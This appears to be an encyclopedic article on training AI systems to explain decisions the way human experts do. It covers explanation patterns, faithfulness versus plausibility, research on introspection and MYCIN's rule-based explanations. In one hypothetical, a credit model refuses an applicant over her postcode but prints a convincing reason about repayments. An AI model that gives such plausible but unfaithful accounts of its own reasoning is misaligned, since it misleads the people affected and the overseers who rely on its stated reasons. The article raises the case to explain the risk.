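# Learning from human explanation strategies: how machines are trained to explain decisions the way experts do

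## What it means to learn an explanation strategy

Learning from human explanation strategies is a family of methods for building AI systems that explain their decisions the way human experts do. Researchers collect explanations from experts, look for recurring forms, and train a system to explain its decisions in those forms. The work belongs to explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. It also draws on older research into how experts can record what they know.

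In an invented example, three loan officers at one bank each refuse an applicant. The bank's rule caps repayments at 40 percent of monthly income.

- The first applicant earns 3,000 a month and would repay 1,500. The officer writes: "Half her pay would go straight out again on debt. One bad month and she misses a payment."
- The second earns 2,400 and would repay 1,080. The officer writes: "Debt service at 45% of income against a ceiling of 40%. Elevated default risk."
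- The third earns 5,000 and would repay 2,300. The officer writes: "Good salary, but with the mortgage and the car he is stretched too far to take this on safely."

The notes share almost no words, and only one mentions the limit. But all three officers give the same reason: repayments take too large a share of income, and someone in that position may stop paying.

### Pattern and strategy

Without their particulars, the officers' explanations reduce to "repayments take a share of income above limit L, which brings a risk of default". A more general form is "X exceeds limit L, which brings risk R". This is an explanation pattern, a reusable form of explanation with open slots. The officers fill X with 50, 45 and 46 percent of income, L with 40 percent and R with default. An engineer could fill the same slots with the pressure in a boiler, the rating of its valve and a burst pipe.

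How much detail to remove from an explanation is a judgement call. The pattern "A because B" fits every explanation, so it is useless, while a pattern that mentions car loans will rarely apply. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes the same trade-off for words, where a successful new word is general enough for people to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

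Real lenders already work from a stock of this kind. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes sample refusal letters, and the first form in its *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists 23 reasons a lender can tick, plus a line for "other". Four of the 23 begin "Unable to verify" and end with credit references, employment, income or residence, so they are one pattern with one slot. The form also includes the three officers' reason, as "Excessive obligations in relation to income". In a second sample letter, the same reason is that current obligations "are excessive in relation to income".

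Philosophers of science described patterns with slots well before machine learning researchers did. In Philip Kitcher's account, which AcaWiki's *Explanatory Unification* summarises, a "general argument pattern" consists of a schematic argument, instructions for filling it in, and a classification of the argument. On this view, a theory explains well when one pattern yields many facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* raises the difficulty that an astronomer can derive the planets' present motions from their future positions as well as from their past ones, using the same sort of premises, yet most people would accept only the derivation from past positions as an explanation. A good pattern therefore also needs a restriction on what may go into its slots, and in many cases that restriction comes from knowledge of what causes what.

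An explanation strategy is a person's or system's way of choosing which pattern and which facts to use in a given situation. Suppose the officers use the limit pattern when repayments would exceed 40 percent of income, and otherwise cite payment history. A fourth applicant would spend only 30 percent of income on repayments but missed three payments last year, so the officer writes about the missed payments. A fifth has both problems. Under this strategy, the officer uses the limit pattern for her, but a colleague at another branch might lead with the missed payments. The colleague knows the same two patterns but has a different strategy. A machine could likewise learn both patterns perfectly and still explain badly because it chooses the wrong one.

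Even this strategy doesn't fit the explanation to the question, which people do without thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to "why this rather than that?", where context determines what "that" is. For example, "Why did you refuse me rather than lend me less?" and "Why did you refuse me and approve my brother, who earns the same?" are about the same refusal but need different facts to answer. Critics reply that van Fraassen relies too heavily on context, since on his account almost any true statement could count as relevant to any other. The more modest lesson for system designers is that a strategy learned from answers to one question may transfer poorly to another.

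### Notation and the four steps

*x* stands for a case (a loan file), *y* for the decision on it (refuse), *e* for the explanation of that decision (the officer's note) and *z* for the pattern behind the explanation. A strategy is a rule that takes *x* and *y* and returns *z*, along with the facts from *x* that fill the slots in *z*. The explanation *e* is the filled pattern put into words.

The first three letters follow *TED* (2019), in which Hind, Wei and colleagues compare their method to training a new loan officer. A supervisor shows the trainee sample applications, with the right action for each and the reason for it, until the trainee can decide new applications and give the same kinds of reasons. Their scheme has no *z*. It gives each distinct explanation its own identifier, and they note the drawback that "insufficient salary" and "salary too low" would count as two explanations.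 Adding *z* lets us treat these as two values of *e* that share the same value of *z*.

The process has four steps.

1. **Recording.** Experts decide cases and put their reasons on record, which yields triples (*x*, *y*, *e*).
2. **Abstracting.** A researcher or an algorithm finds the *z* behind each *e* and works out when the experts use it.
3. **Training.** A system learns to produce *y* and *e* for cases it has not seen, with *z* as a guide.
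4. **Testing.** Researchers check whether *e* helps the people who read it, and whether it states what produced *y*.

The first two steps predate the current technology. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) describe them as the usual stages of work on expertise. Elicitation draws out what experts know through interviews or recordings of them thinking aloud, and representation then sets it down as decision trees or if-then rules. They identify the weakness of this approach by quoting the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "we can know more than we can tell". An officer may write about the repayment share when a carelessly completed form was what first put him off. His note is then an incomplete account of his decision, and a machine that copies it will leave out the same reason.

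Two training methods, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, recur in the third step. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned language from a large body of text and continues its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as loan files with their decisions and notes. Each example shifts the model's internal numbers, called weights, making the model more likely to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights so that the model gives answers like the high-scoring ones more often.

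### Facts, form and wording

A machine that learns from the three officers can copy the facts they cite, and might then write "half her pay" about an applicant who would spend a fifth of hers. It can copy their wording, and write that every applicant is "stretched too far". Or it can copy the form of their argument and fill in the details from each new file, which is what learning a pattern should mean.

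Language models do sometimes copy facts from worked examples in their prompts. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that was given an example about making two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, where the useful trick was to split the digits into two groups that each sum to around 18. The new problem was about divisibility by 22. Both problems mentioned the digits 1 to 8, and the model reused the trick instead of working from what divisibility by 22 requires (an even last digit, and an alternating digit sum that is divisible by 11). Models also miss insights in the example that would have transferred. Both failures are reasons to include an abstracting step, since the officers' notes alone don't show a model which parts are reusable.

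Other evidence suggests that a model can learn form largely separately from content. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a language model on long reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Training on incorrect samples, or on traces without their typical reasoning keywords, made little difference to performance, but the structure of the traces was critical. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach a form, but also slightly alarming, because a model can evidently learn well-structured reasoning from examples with wrong content. The researchers measured performance on reasoning tasks, so the result bears only indirectly on explanations that someone will read.

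A model's reply can also be well worded without taking the form of an expert's explanation. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models replying to the same student errors. The larger models came close to the experts in average rated quality. But the models underused the conversational moves characteristic of experts (those studied included restating what the student said and pressing for reasoning), and their replies were longer, more polite and more varied in vocabulary. A reader judging by tone and polish could easily mistake such a reply for an expert's.

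### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose the bank now trains a machine on its past decisions and the officers' notes. The machine refuses the second applicant and prints: "Repayments would take 45% of income, above the limit of 40%, which brings a risk of default." Each fact is correct, the pattern is right, and a senior officer would sign the note. But the machine refused her because earlier borrowers in her postcode often defaulted. If someone changed the repayments in her file to 30% of income and ran it again, the machine would still refuse her.

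The machine's note in the postcode case is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's decision. They think this combination may be the worst possible. Their example is a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

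An explanation can also be faithful but baffling, as when another machine refuses an applicant because of the age of her car and prints exactly that reason. US rules on credit refusals cover this case. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the factors it actually scored, including "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, and may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". In the terms used here, the rule requires true facts but does not prescribe the rest of the explanation pattern.

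The CFPB appendix adds that a lender does not satisfy the rule by ticking the closest reason on the list if its actual reason was different. A lender that looks only at references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". A machine with a fixed set of patterns is prone to the same mistake, because one of them will always be the closest match.

European law requires both properties. *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerned a customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract of €10 a month. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied" in a way the customer can understand. Handing over the algorithm would fail the second condition. The court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result could help. In the loan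 example, this means telling the applicant that the bank would have approved her at 40 percent. That statement is easy to understand and to check against the machine, and it is false for the postcode machine.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation is shorter than the process behind the decision and so always loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and on which cases, instead of looking for a single counterexample. For example, the limit pattern might describe the machine's refusals accurately at 60 percent of income but poorly at 41 percent. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility, or being convincing, is an aim of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation, and that pursuing it in AI is an ethical issue. This concern applies to the methods discussed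 here, because training on human explanations pushes a system towards what people find convincing and, as a later section proves, need not make it faithful.

### The contrast with probing the model

Much of explainable AI starts from the machine instead. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) divide the methods for language models into those that explain single outputs and those that study the inner workings, known as mechanistic interpretability. A common way to explain a single output is to score the input features, which here means giving each item in the loan file a number for how much it moved the decision. For the postcode machine, a good scoring method should put the postcode at the top, which the polished note failed to do. But the applicant gets a column of numbers with no limit, risk or argument, so the scores need translating. Hind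 and colleagues say their approach tries to replicate a human expert's reasoning and does not probe the model's, so explanations learned this way need checking against the machine. Feature scores need checking too, since Jacovi and Goldberg warn that even a supposedly "inherently interpretable" method must be shown to be faithful.

### Why people want human forms, and what those forms may lose

The case for human forms of explanation depends on who is reading. Hind and colleagues distinguish the people a decision affects, the professionals who act on a system's advice, regulators, and the engineers who build the system. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly and what she could change, and has little patience for formulas. A senior loan officer wants terms she can check against the file, and she can verify 45 percent and 40 percent in a minute.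 A fixed list of reasons also helps a regulator, because someone can read all of it and check whether every reason is lawful. Only the engineers are clearly better off with the machine's internals. Anyone who hopes to oversee a more capable system by reading what it writes is in the regulator's position, except that an unfaithful explanation would defeat the purpose.

The drawback is that a machine may have reasons that fit no form of explanation people use. Hewitt and colleagues point to the 37th move of the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, AlphaGo won, and people still don't understand whatever general idea was behind it. Hewitt and colleagues assume that machines and people divide up the world differently. They grant that a long enough description in ordinary words might cover any concept, but object that such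 descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. The chess program AlphaZero gives some ground for optimism, because researchers extracted concepts from it that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that people should coin new words for machine concepts.

Even an ordinary credit model could refuse someone over a combination of forty items that no loan officer has ever had a name for. Hind and colleagues note that their system gives only explanations its human teachers supplied, which they consider an advantage for auditing. But that applicant would receive a reason that was written for someone else's case.

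## Recording experts' explanations and checking them against their decisions

A loan officer's note shows how loan officers explain refusals, but it may not show why that officer refused that applicant. A researcher who only wants the forms of explanation can accept any note that an experienced officer would sign. If the machine should also learn what officers base their decisions on, the notes have to be true, and the likelihood of that depends partly on how the researcher collects them.

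### Ways of recording

In a think-aloud protocol, the officer says whatever passes through his mind as he reads the file: "Salary 2,400. Mortgage, car, that's a lot already. And now another 300? No." The recording preserves the order in which he considered the facts, as well as any options he rejected. But it is hard to read, and someone has to transcribe it and work out what the fragments refer to. Talking also interferes with fast tasks, such as playing the video game Frogger. A later section describes a system trained on recordings of Frogger players.

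If the officer explains his decisions afterwards, he can work undisturbed and will speak in whole sentences. But by then he may have forgotten things, and he may describe the rest as more orderly than it was.

Cognitive task analysis adds an interviewer. In one common form, the critical decision method, the expert picks a difficult case he handled and goes through it with the interviewer several times. They first establish the sequence of events, then what he noticed and considered at each point, and finally what he would have done if some fact had been different. The "what if" questions are especially useful for learning a strategy because they show where the expert would switch from one pattern to another. The method takes hours of expert time for a handful of cases, and the interviewer's questions shape the answers. It also tends to produce a general account of the job, whereas a training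 set needs a separate explanation for each case. A later section discusses interviews of this kind with mathematics tutors.

Written annotation is the cheapest method and fits the triples (*x*, *y*, *e*) directly. The annotator reads a case and types a sentence about it, or highlights the words that matter, and can do this for hundreds of cases. Often, though, the annotator is shown a decision that has already been made. An officer who opens a file marked "refused" and explains the refusal is giving reasons why a person might refuse, since he has made no decision of his own to report.

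### What people can report

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the standard account of when to trust what people say about their thinking. Roughly, a person can report what he is attending to at the moment, which is whatever is in his short-term memory. If that is already in words or numbers, saying it aloud neither changes nor slows his thinking. If it is something else, such as the look of a crowded bank statement, finding the words takes time, but his thinking still follows the same course. When a researcher asks for reasons, however, he has to look for connections he wasn't attending to. This changes the task, and part of what he says comes from the search instead of from the decision. In think-aloud studies, researchers therefore tell people to keep talking and avoid asking them to explain themselves.

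Timing matters for the same reason. People can still recall most of what they attended to just after a task lasting a few seconds. After a longer task, they have to retrieve it from long-term memory and may fill the gaps with inference. Asking "What were you thinking when you read her salary?" is safer than asking "Why did you refuse her?", which invites more inference.

Even a good protocol misses some reasoning, because people stop attending to steps they have practised well. A trainee says aloud that he is dividing 1,080 by 2,400, while an officer with twenty years of experience sees that 1,080 out of 2,400 is too much and doesn't explain how. Protocols may therefore record the least from the people whose reasoning is most worth recording.

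This account poses a problem for anyone collecting explanations, because asking for an explanation makes a report less reliable. A partial remedy is to have the officer think aloud on each file and write his note afterwards, then check whether the fact in the note came up in the recording. Its absence proves little, because he may have noticed it without saying so. But a note about missed payments is suspect if the officer never opened the payment history.

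### Stockings, novels and job applicants

Other psychologists were much less optimistic. In *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, Hurlburt (1990) treats Ericsson and Simon's debate with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson as typical of how polarised opinion on introspection had become.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reversed Polanyi's remark by arguing that people sometimes tell more than they can know. In one of their studies, an interviewer asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Nearly everyone said no when the interviewer then asked directly whether position could have affected their choice.

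People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. In another study, 152 students read a passage from the novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86 percent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

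The most damaging case for elicitation may be an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questions. For some people, Maier first twirled a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped, so their sincere accounts of how they solved the problem would have taught a learner the wrong thing.

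Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons judge which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than looking inward. If so, an outsider with the same theories should give the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the woman on four qualities and then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments.

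| Rating | Correlation between participants' reports and the facts' actual effects | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

Participants correctly reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but not what influenced their other three judgments. In all four cases, their reports mostly matched the observers' guesses. Each correlation rests on only five facts, so the exact values don't mean much, but the contrast between intelligence and the other judgments is large. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report doesn't by itself show self-knowledge. They proposed a stricter test, under which a person is aware of an influence only if his report is more accurate than that of an observer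 given only a general description of the situation.

Loan officers share a clear theory of why banks refuse people, the 40 percent rule, so a note that cites it will usually be right, whether or not the officer knows how he reached his decision. But an officer put off by an untidy form would also be likely to cite repayments, and so would his colleagues. Because their errors would all favor the same explanation, collecting more notes would not average them out.

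### How far the sceptical evidence goes

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own predictions about what would matter were no better than the participants' reports. The influences they found explained only part of people's behavior, so someone who named a different cause may have named a more important one. A shopper might also deny choosing by position to avoid looking silly.

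Embarrassment and ignorance need different remedies. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, distinguish thoughts people try to keep out of mind from mental processes inaccessible to consciousness, and they think inaccessibility is the more common obstacle. A promise of anonymity might get an officer to admit that he disliked the applicant's manner, but it can't help him report something he never noticed.

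Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When the critics reanalysed the job applicant data, they found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own processes. The design also poses a difficulty, because each participant saw only one version of the file and so couldn't have observed the "actual effect" of a fact, which is a difference between group averages.

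Nisbett and Wilson also concede that their studies don't rule out accurate reports, for instance if a researcher interrupted people in the middle of a decision and told them to attend to their thinking. Thinking aloud comes close to that. The two camps therefore disagree less about practice than their debate suggests, since both give researchers reason to distrust answers to "why" questions asked after the event, and most written explanations are produced that way.

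### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's paper was perhaps the most cited in recent work on consciousness, but that no experimental programme was continuing it. They had developed a new method to fill this gap. It detects when individuals give reasons for a choice they did not make, which also avoids the problem of group averages.

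Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. In three of these trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

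The researchers analysed 354 switches. Participants noticed 46 of them (13 percent) at the time, and no more than 26 percent even when the count includes those they claimed in later interviews to have noticed. Having unlimited time helped somewhat, but using pairs of faces that looked less alike made no difference. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84 percent said they would have spotted such a switch if someone had tried it.

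Some participants explained their choice by citing a feature that only the woman in the switched photograph had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. That feature cannot have been the reason for their choice. A few described the woman they had originally chosen, for instance by praising her smile when the woman in the switched photograph looked solemn. Most explanations were too general to match to either face.

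Johansson and colleagues also compared these explanations with ones the same participants gave for choices that had not been switched. Raters who did not know which was which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. The two sets were also similar in length and amount of laughter. The one difference was that participants questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but in only 5 percent of those explanations. Deleting vague or hesitant notes from a corpus would therefore remove few of the false ones.

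This doesn't show that ordinary explanations are usually invented. Johansson and colleagues mention that radical reading without adopting it, and they couldn't tell which explanations of untouched choices were true. The choices were also quick judgements about strangers with nothing at stake, and the researchers have no doubt that most participants would have caught the switches if told to look for them. An officer who has spent an hour on a mortgage file may be harder to fool. Still, the same group got similar results with tastes and smells, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* describes extensions of the method well beyond faces. Many participants fail to notice the manipulation even when researchers account for attention and engagement.

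A training project can repeat this experiment by accident. Suppose the bank's database records the wrong decision for one file in fifty, and an officer annotates his old files a year later. If a file he approved is recorded as a refusal, he may well give a fluent reason for refusing it.

### Evidence that people know their own weights

Many decisions involve options that differ in several ways, as flats differ in rent, size and distance from work. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies of such choices. Participants chose between options and then reported how they believed they had chosen. The researchers fitted computational models to the choices to infer the process each participant had used, then compared it with the participant's own description.

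A simple model of this kind gives every option a score, *V* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …, where each *a* is an attribute of the option (its size, for example) and each *w* is the weight the person gives that attribute. The person tends to choose the option with the higher score. From enough choices, a program can find the weights that best reproduce them, and a researcher can then ask the person how much each attribute mattered and compare the answers with those weights. Some people don't add up all the attributes and simply take the cheapest flat, so Morris and colleagues designed their method to allow for different strategies.

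Morris and colleagues found that the self-reports were more accurate than the reports of informed third-party observers, and they conclude that people often know how they made such choices. This comparison is close to the test Nisbett and Wilson set. Their theory can explain why people were accurate here, because the attributes were visible and plausible reasons. It explains less well why people did better than observers, who could draw on the same shared theories.

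A student thesis by Farber (2026) found the opposite for food. In the study, 471 participants each made 27 choices between pairs of foods that differed on nine attributes, then ranked the attributes by importance. Only 12.9 percent ranked first the attribute that best explained their choices, compared with about 11 percent expected from random guessing. But 27 choices is very little data to estimate nine weights, so the study may often have misidentified the attribute that best explained a participant's choices, and its result shouldn't count for much against five published studies.

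A loan file is a list of named attributes, much like a listing for a flat, so the findings of Morris and colleagues are fairly encouraging for credit decisions. They are less informative about decisions that depend on the feel of an interview, where nobody has written down the attributes. It is also easier to know how much weight one generally gives each attribute than to know what decided a particular case. A loan officer might correctly say that the size of the repayments matters most to him, then cite it for an applicant he refused because of her missed payments.

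### Looking at a picture to explain it

In *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used an eye tracker to watch people while they explained, which none of the studies above did. They showed 62 people 160 pictures from 20 categories, including lions, lemons, brooms and sofas. Participants first named each picture's category aloud as soon as they recognised it. They then saw the same pictures again with the correct label, and typed why the label fitted, based on how they had classified the picture earlier. They had to imagine a reader who didn't know the categories, such as a very young child, and give enough information for that reader to learn them.

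The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model to each person's eye movements on each picture. This statistical model summarises the person's gaze as a few regions of the picture and the probabilities of moving between them. An algorithm then sorted the participants into two groups by how they looked at the pictures. In both tasks, one group kept to small regions, mostly on the main object, and the other looked more widely. Qi and colleagues call these strategies "focused" and "explorative". Because the researchers set the number of groups at two in advance, it is safer to treat the strategies as two ends of a scale than as two distinct types of explainer.

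People looked around much more when explaining than when classifying, by about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. A person's position on the scale in one task didn't significantly predict their position in the other (the correlation was .16), so a researcher couldn't have worked out how someone recognises a lion by watching them explain it. Qi and colleagues suggest that people need only enough information to decide when classifying, but look for everything relevant when explaining. A focused gaze was quicker for classifying, with average responses of 945 milliseconds against 1,015 and no difference in accuracy.

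Participants with the explorative strategy used more visual words in their explanations, such as "black and white stripes", while those with the focused strategy used more words close in meaning to the label, as "chair" is to "sofa". Two computer vision specialists rated how well each explanation would teach a beginner, on a scale from 1 to 7. The explorative group's explanations averaged 4.4 and the focused group's averaged 3.7. Another 124 people read the explanations without the pictures and guessed the category. They were right 63 percent of the time with the focused group's explanations and 53 percent with the explorative group's. An explanation like "a kind of chair for several people" helps a reader who already knows what a sofa is, but wouldn't teach a small child much about what one looks like.

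The teaching result calls for some caution. Qi and colleagues told the specialists to judge whether the explanation taught the category through visual features, which favours visual explanations, and no beginner tried to learn from the explanations. Most participants also wrote in a second language, though the researchers allowed for differences in their English.

### Comparison with saliency maps

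Qi and colleagues then compared people's gaze with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to a machine's answer. They made the maps for a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same pictures, using two kinds of methods. RISE covers random parts of a picture and records how much the classifier's confidence in its answer changes. Grad-CAM uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer's score is to each part of one of the classifier's internal layers. They also included a version of RISE that corrects for how unevenly the random masks cover a picture.

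All the maps resembled people's gaze when explaining more than their gaze when classifying, and they were most similar to the gaze of the explorative explainers. The corrected RISE maps matched human gaze best, followed by ordinary RISE and then Grad-CAM. Qi and colleagues think RISE does better because it finds causes by changing the input and observing the result, and people like explanations that point to observable causes.

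A control comparison makes this less impressive. The researchers also compared the gaze of explorative explainers with outlines that people had traced around the object in each picture. These outlines contain no information about the classifier, but they matched the gaze better than Grad-CAM did and about as well as ordinary RISE. Only the corrected RISE matched it better than the outlines did.

A map's resemblance to human gaze measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness, because the classifier processes the whole picture at once, without eye movements. The study also complicates the use of human gaze as a benchmark, because the same map scores differently depending on whose gaze was recorded and whether they were classifying or explaining.

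For anyone recording experts, the most useful finding is that gaze shifted between deciding and explaining. But the two tasks differed in several ways. When explaining, participants had already seen the picture, knew the answer, had no need to hurry and were writing for an imaginary child. Some of the extra looking probably came from the instruction to teach. If participants had been told to report only what they noticed the first time, their gaze might have been narrower and their explanations duller, but the study can't be used to estimate how much narrower.

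### Building a training corpus

An expert who explains a decision may be describing how he made it, justifying it to someone who might object, or teaching someone else to make it. An officer could explain his decision about an applicant in three different ways, depending on which of these he was asked to do.

- Asked what went through his mind, he says: "The form was a mess, so I was already wary, and then I saw the repayments."
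- Asked for a reason that will survive a complaint, he writes: "Debt service at 45% of income against a ceiling of 40%."
- Asked to train a new colleague, he explains: "Add up all the repayments first, including the car. Above 40% we refuse, because one bad month can put people behind."

All of his explanations may be honest. But a machine trained on a corpus that mixes them without labels learns to treat them as interchangeable, even though only the first mentions the untidy form. This is easy to fix by storing the exact instruction alongside each triple (*x*, *y*, *e*).

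Chenhao Tan makes a related complaint about the datasets of human explanations used to train language systems. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) sorts their contents into proximal mechanisms, evidence and procedures. For a refused loan, a mechanism would be how heavy repayments lead to missed ones, evidence would be the two figures an annotator highlights in the file, and a procedure would be the rule to refuse anyone above 40 percent. Tan notes that psychologists wouldn't count a procedure as an explanation. Annotators also struggle to answer "why does this case have this label?", so dataset builders ask more specific questions, which each lead to a different kind of answer. He adds that explaining a decision can take a deeper understanding than making it, so people may be unable to give valid explanations for some tasks, as was arguably true of the shoppers with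 the stockings.

The instruction to give experts depends on what the machine is for. A tutoring system needs explanations that teach, while a machine that people will oversee by reading its reasons needs examples of honest description, which are the hardest to get. Experts thinking aloud are probably the best source of these, although someone must turn the fragments into readable notes and may add a justification while doing so.

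Researchers can also test their experts before training a model. They could estimate how much weight a loan officer gave each factor in his past decisions, then ask him to state those weights and a colleague to guess them. If the officer's answers are no more accurate than the colleague's, his notes probably contain only what any loan officer would say about any refusal. To check a single note, researchers can change the fact the officer cited and mix the altered file in with new ones some weeks later, when he is unlikely to remember it. If he cited repayments of 45 percent and still refuses the applicant at 30, his note can stay in the corpus as an example of how officers argue, but researchers shouldn't use it to teach a machine how he decides.

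## Building explanation types by hand

To turn a few thousand of its officers' notes into explanation patterns, a bank needs someone to read the notes, decide which ones share a form, and describe each form well enough for a machine to reuse it. Researchers did this by hand long before algorithms could help. The builders of expert systems, programs that reach decisions by applying if-then rules that programmers write with the help of specialists, were among the first.

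### What the order of conditions hid

A team at Stanford University built MYCIN, the best-known expert system, in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. MYCIN asked the doctor questions about the patient, and the doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a question. The team guessed early on that doctors would want this. Almost ten years later, according to *Explanation as a Topic*, a survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for such a program.

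Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives a simplified version of MYCIN's rule 535:

IF

1. the infection that requires treatment is meningitis,
2. only circumstantial evidence is available,
3. the meningitis is bacterial,
4. the patient is over 17, and
5. the patient is an alcoholic,

THEN there is evidence that the cause may be the bacterium *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

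The numbers give the strength of the evidence, although Clancey notes that they also reflect how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing a treatment.

The order of the five conditions is logically irrelevant because all of them must hold, but MYCIN checked them from top to bottom. When it lacked a fact, it tried other rules that could supply the fact, or asked the doctor. It therefore established first whether the patient had meningitis, then whether the meningitis was bacterial, and only then looked at particular bacteria. This order follows a diagnostic strategy of starting with a broad class of disease and narrowing it down. The fourth condition prevents the program from asking whether a small child drinks. If conditions 4 and 5 were swapped, MYCIN would reach the same diagnoses but would sometimes ask that question.

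Clancey discovered how much the order of a rule's conditions mattered when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The people who wrote the rules had seen no need to record why they put the conditions in that order, so the program couldn't explain it when a student asked. A student could find out that MYCIN was applying rule 535, but not that it was narrowing down from a general disease to a specific one.

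Some of the ordering had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. It asked about crowded living conditions before drinking because the first question came from rule 533 and the second from rule 535. A medical student would expect a better reason, and a fluent explainer could easily have supplied a plausible one, but it would not have reflected how MYCIN chose the order.

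### Reasons behind the rules

The rules also didn't include their justifications. One forbade the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN's rules mentioned neither bones nor teeth. When the team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they followed in practice. They resemble the officer with twenty years of experience who sees at once that 1,080 out of 2,400 is too much.

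Clancey sorted the justifications into four kinds. Some rules identify a thing by its properties, as when laboratory findings suggest a type of bacterium. Others rest on a definition, or on common knowledge, such as that male patients aren't pregnant. Stating the property, definition or fact is enough to explain these rules. The remaining rules rest on a cause, and they are harder to explain because a causal explanation can always go into more detail. Explaining the tetracycline rule, for instance, leads within a few steps to the theory of chemical bonds.

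He solved this by finding the level at which the causal stories resemble each other. Bacterial infections tend to follow one script, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of the infection, multiplies there and causes symptoms. A demonstration program explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by restating the facts in each rule as steps in this script. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. The explanation pattern is roughly "fact X makes step S of an infection possible". The program left out the other steps, which a doctor can fill in but a patient probably can't.

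Clancey also gives an example of a false but useful explanation. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis, even though biological research had discredited this account. An explanation pattern collected from good teachers may therefore be a poor model for a machine that has to give true reasons.

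### Stating the strategy separately

Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes a reorganised and extended version of MYCIN that remedies the hidden strategy by keeping diagnostic strategy apart from medical knowledge. The strategy consists of meta-rules, which are rules about what to do next and which other rules to apply. One of them, "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them," mentions no disease. A separate layer of labels connects it to medicine by marking, for example, the bacterium listeria as an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis.

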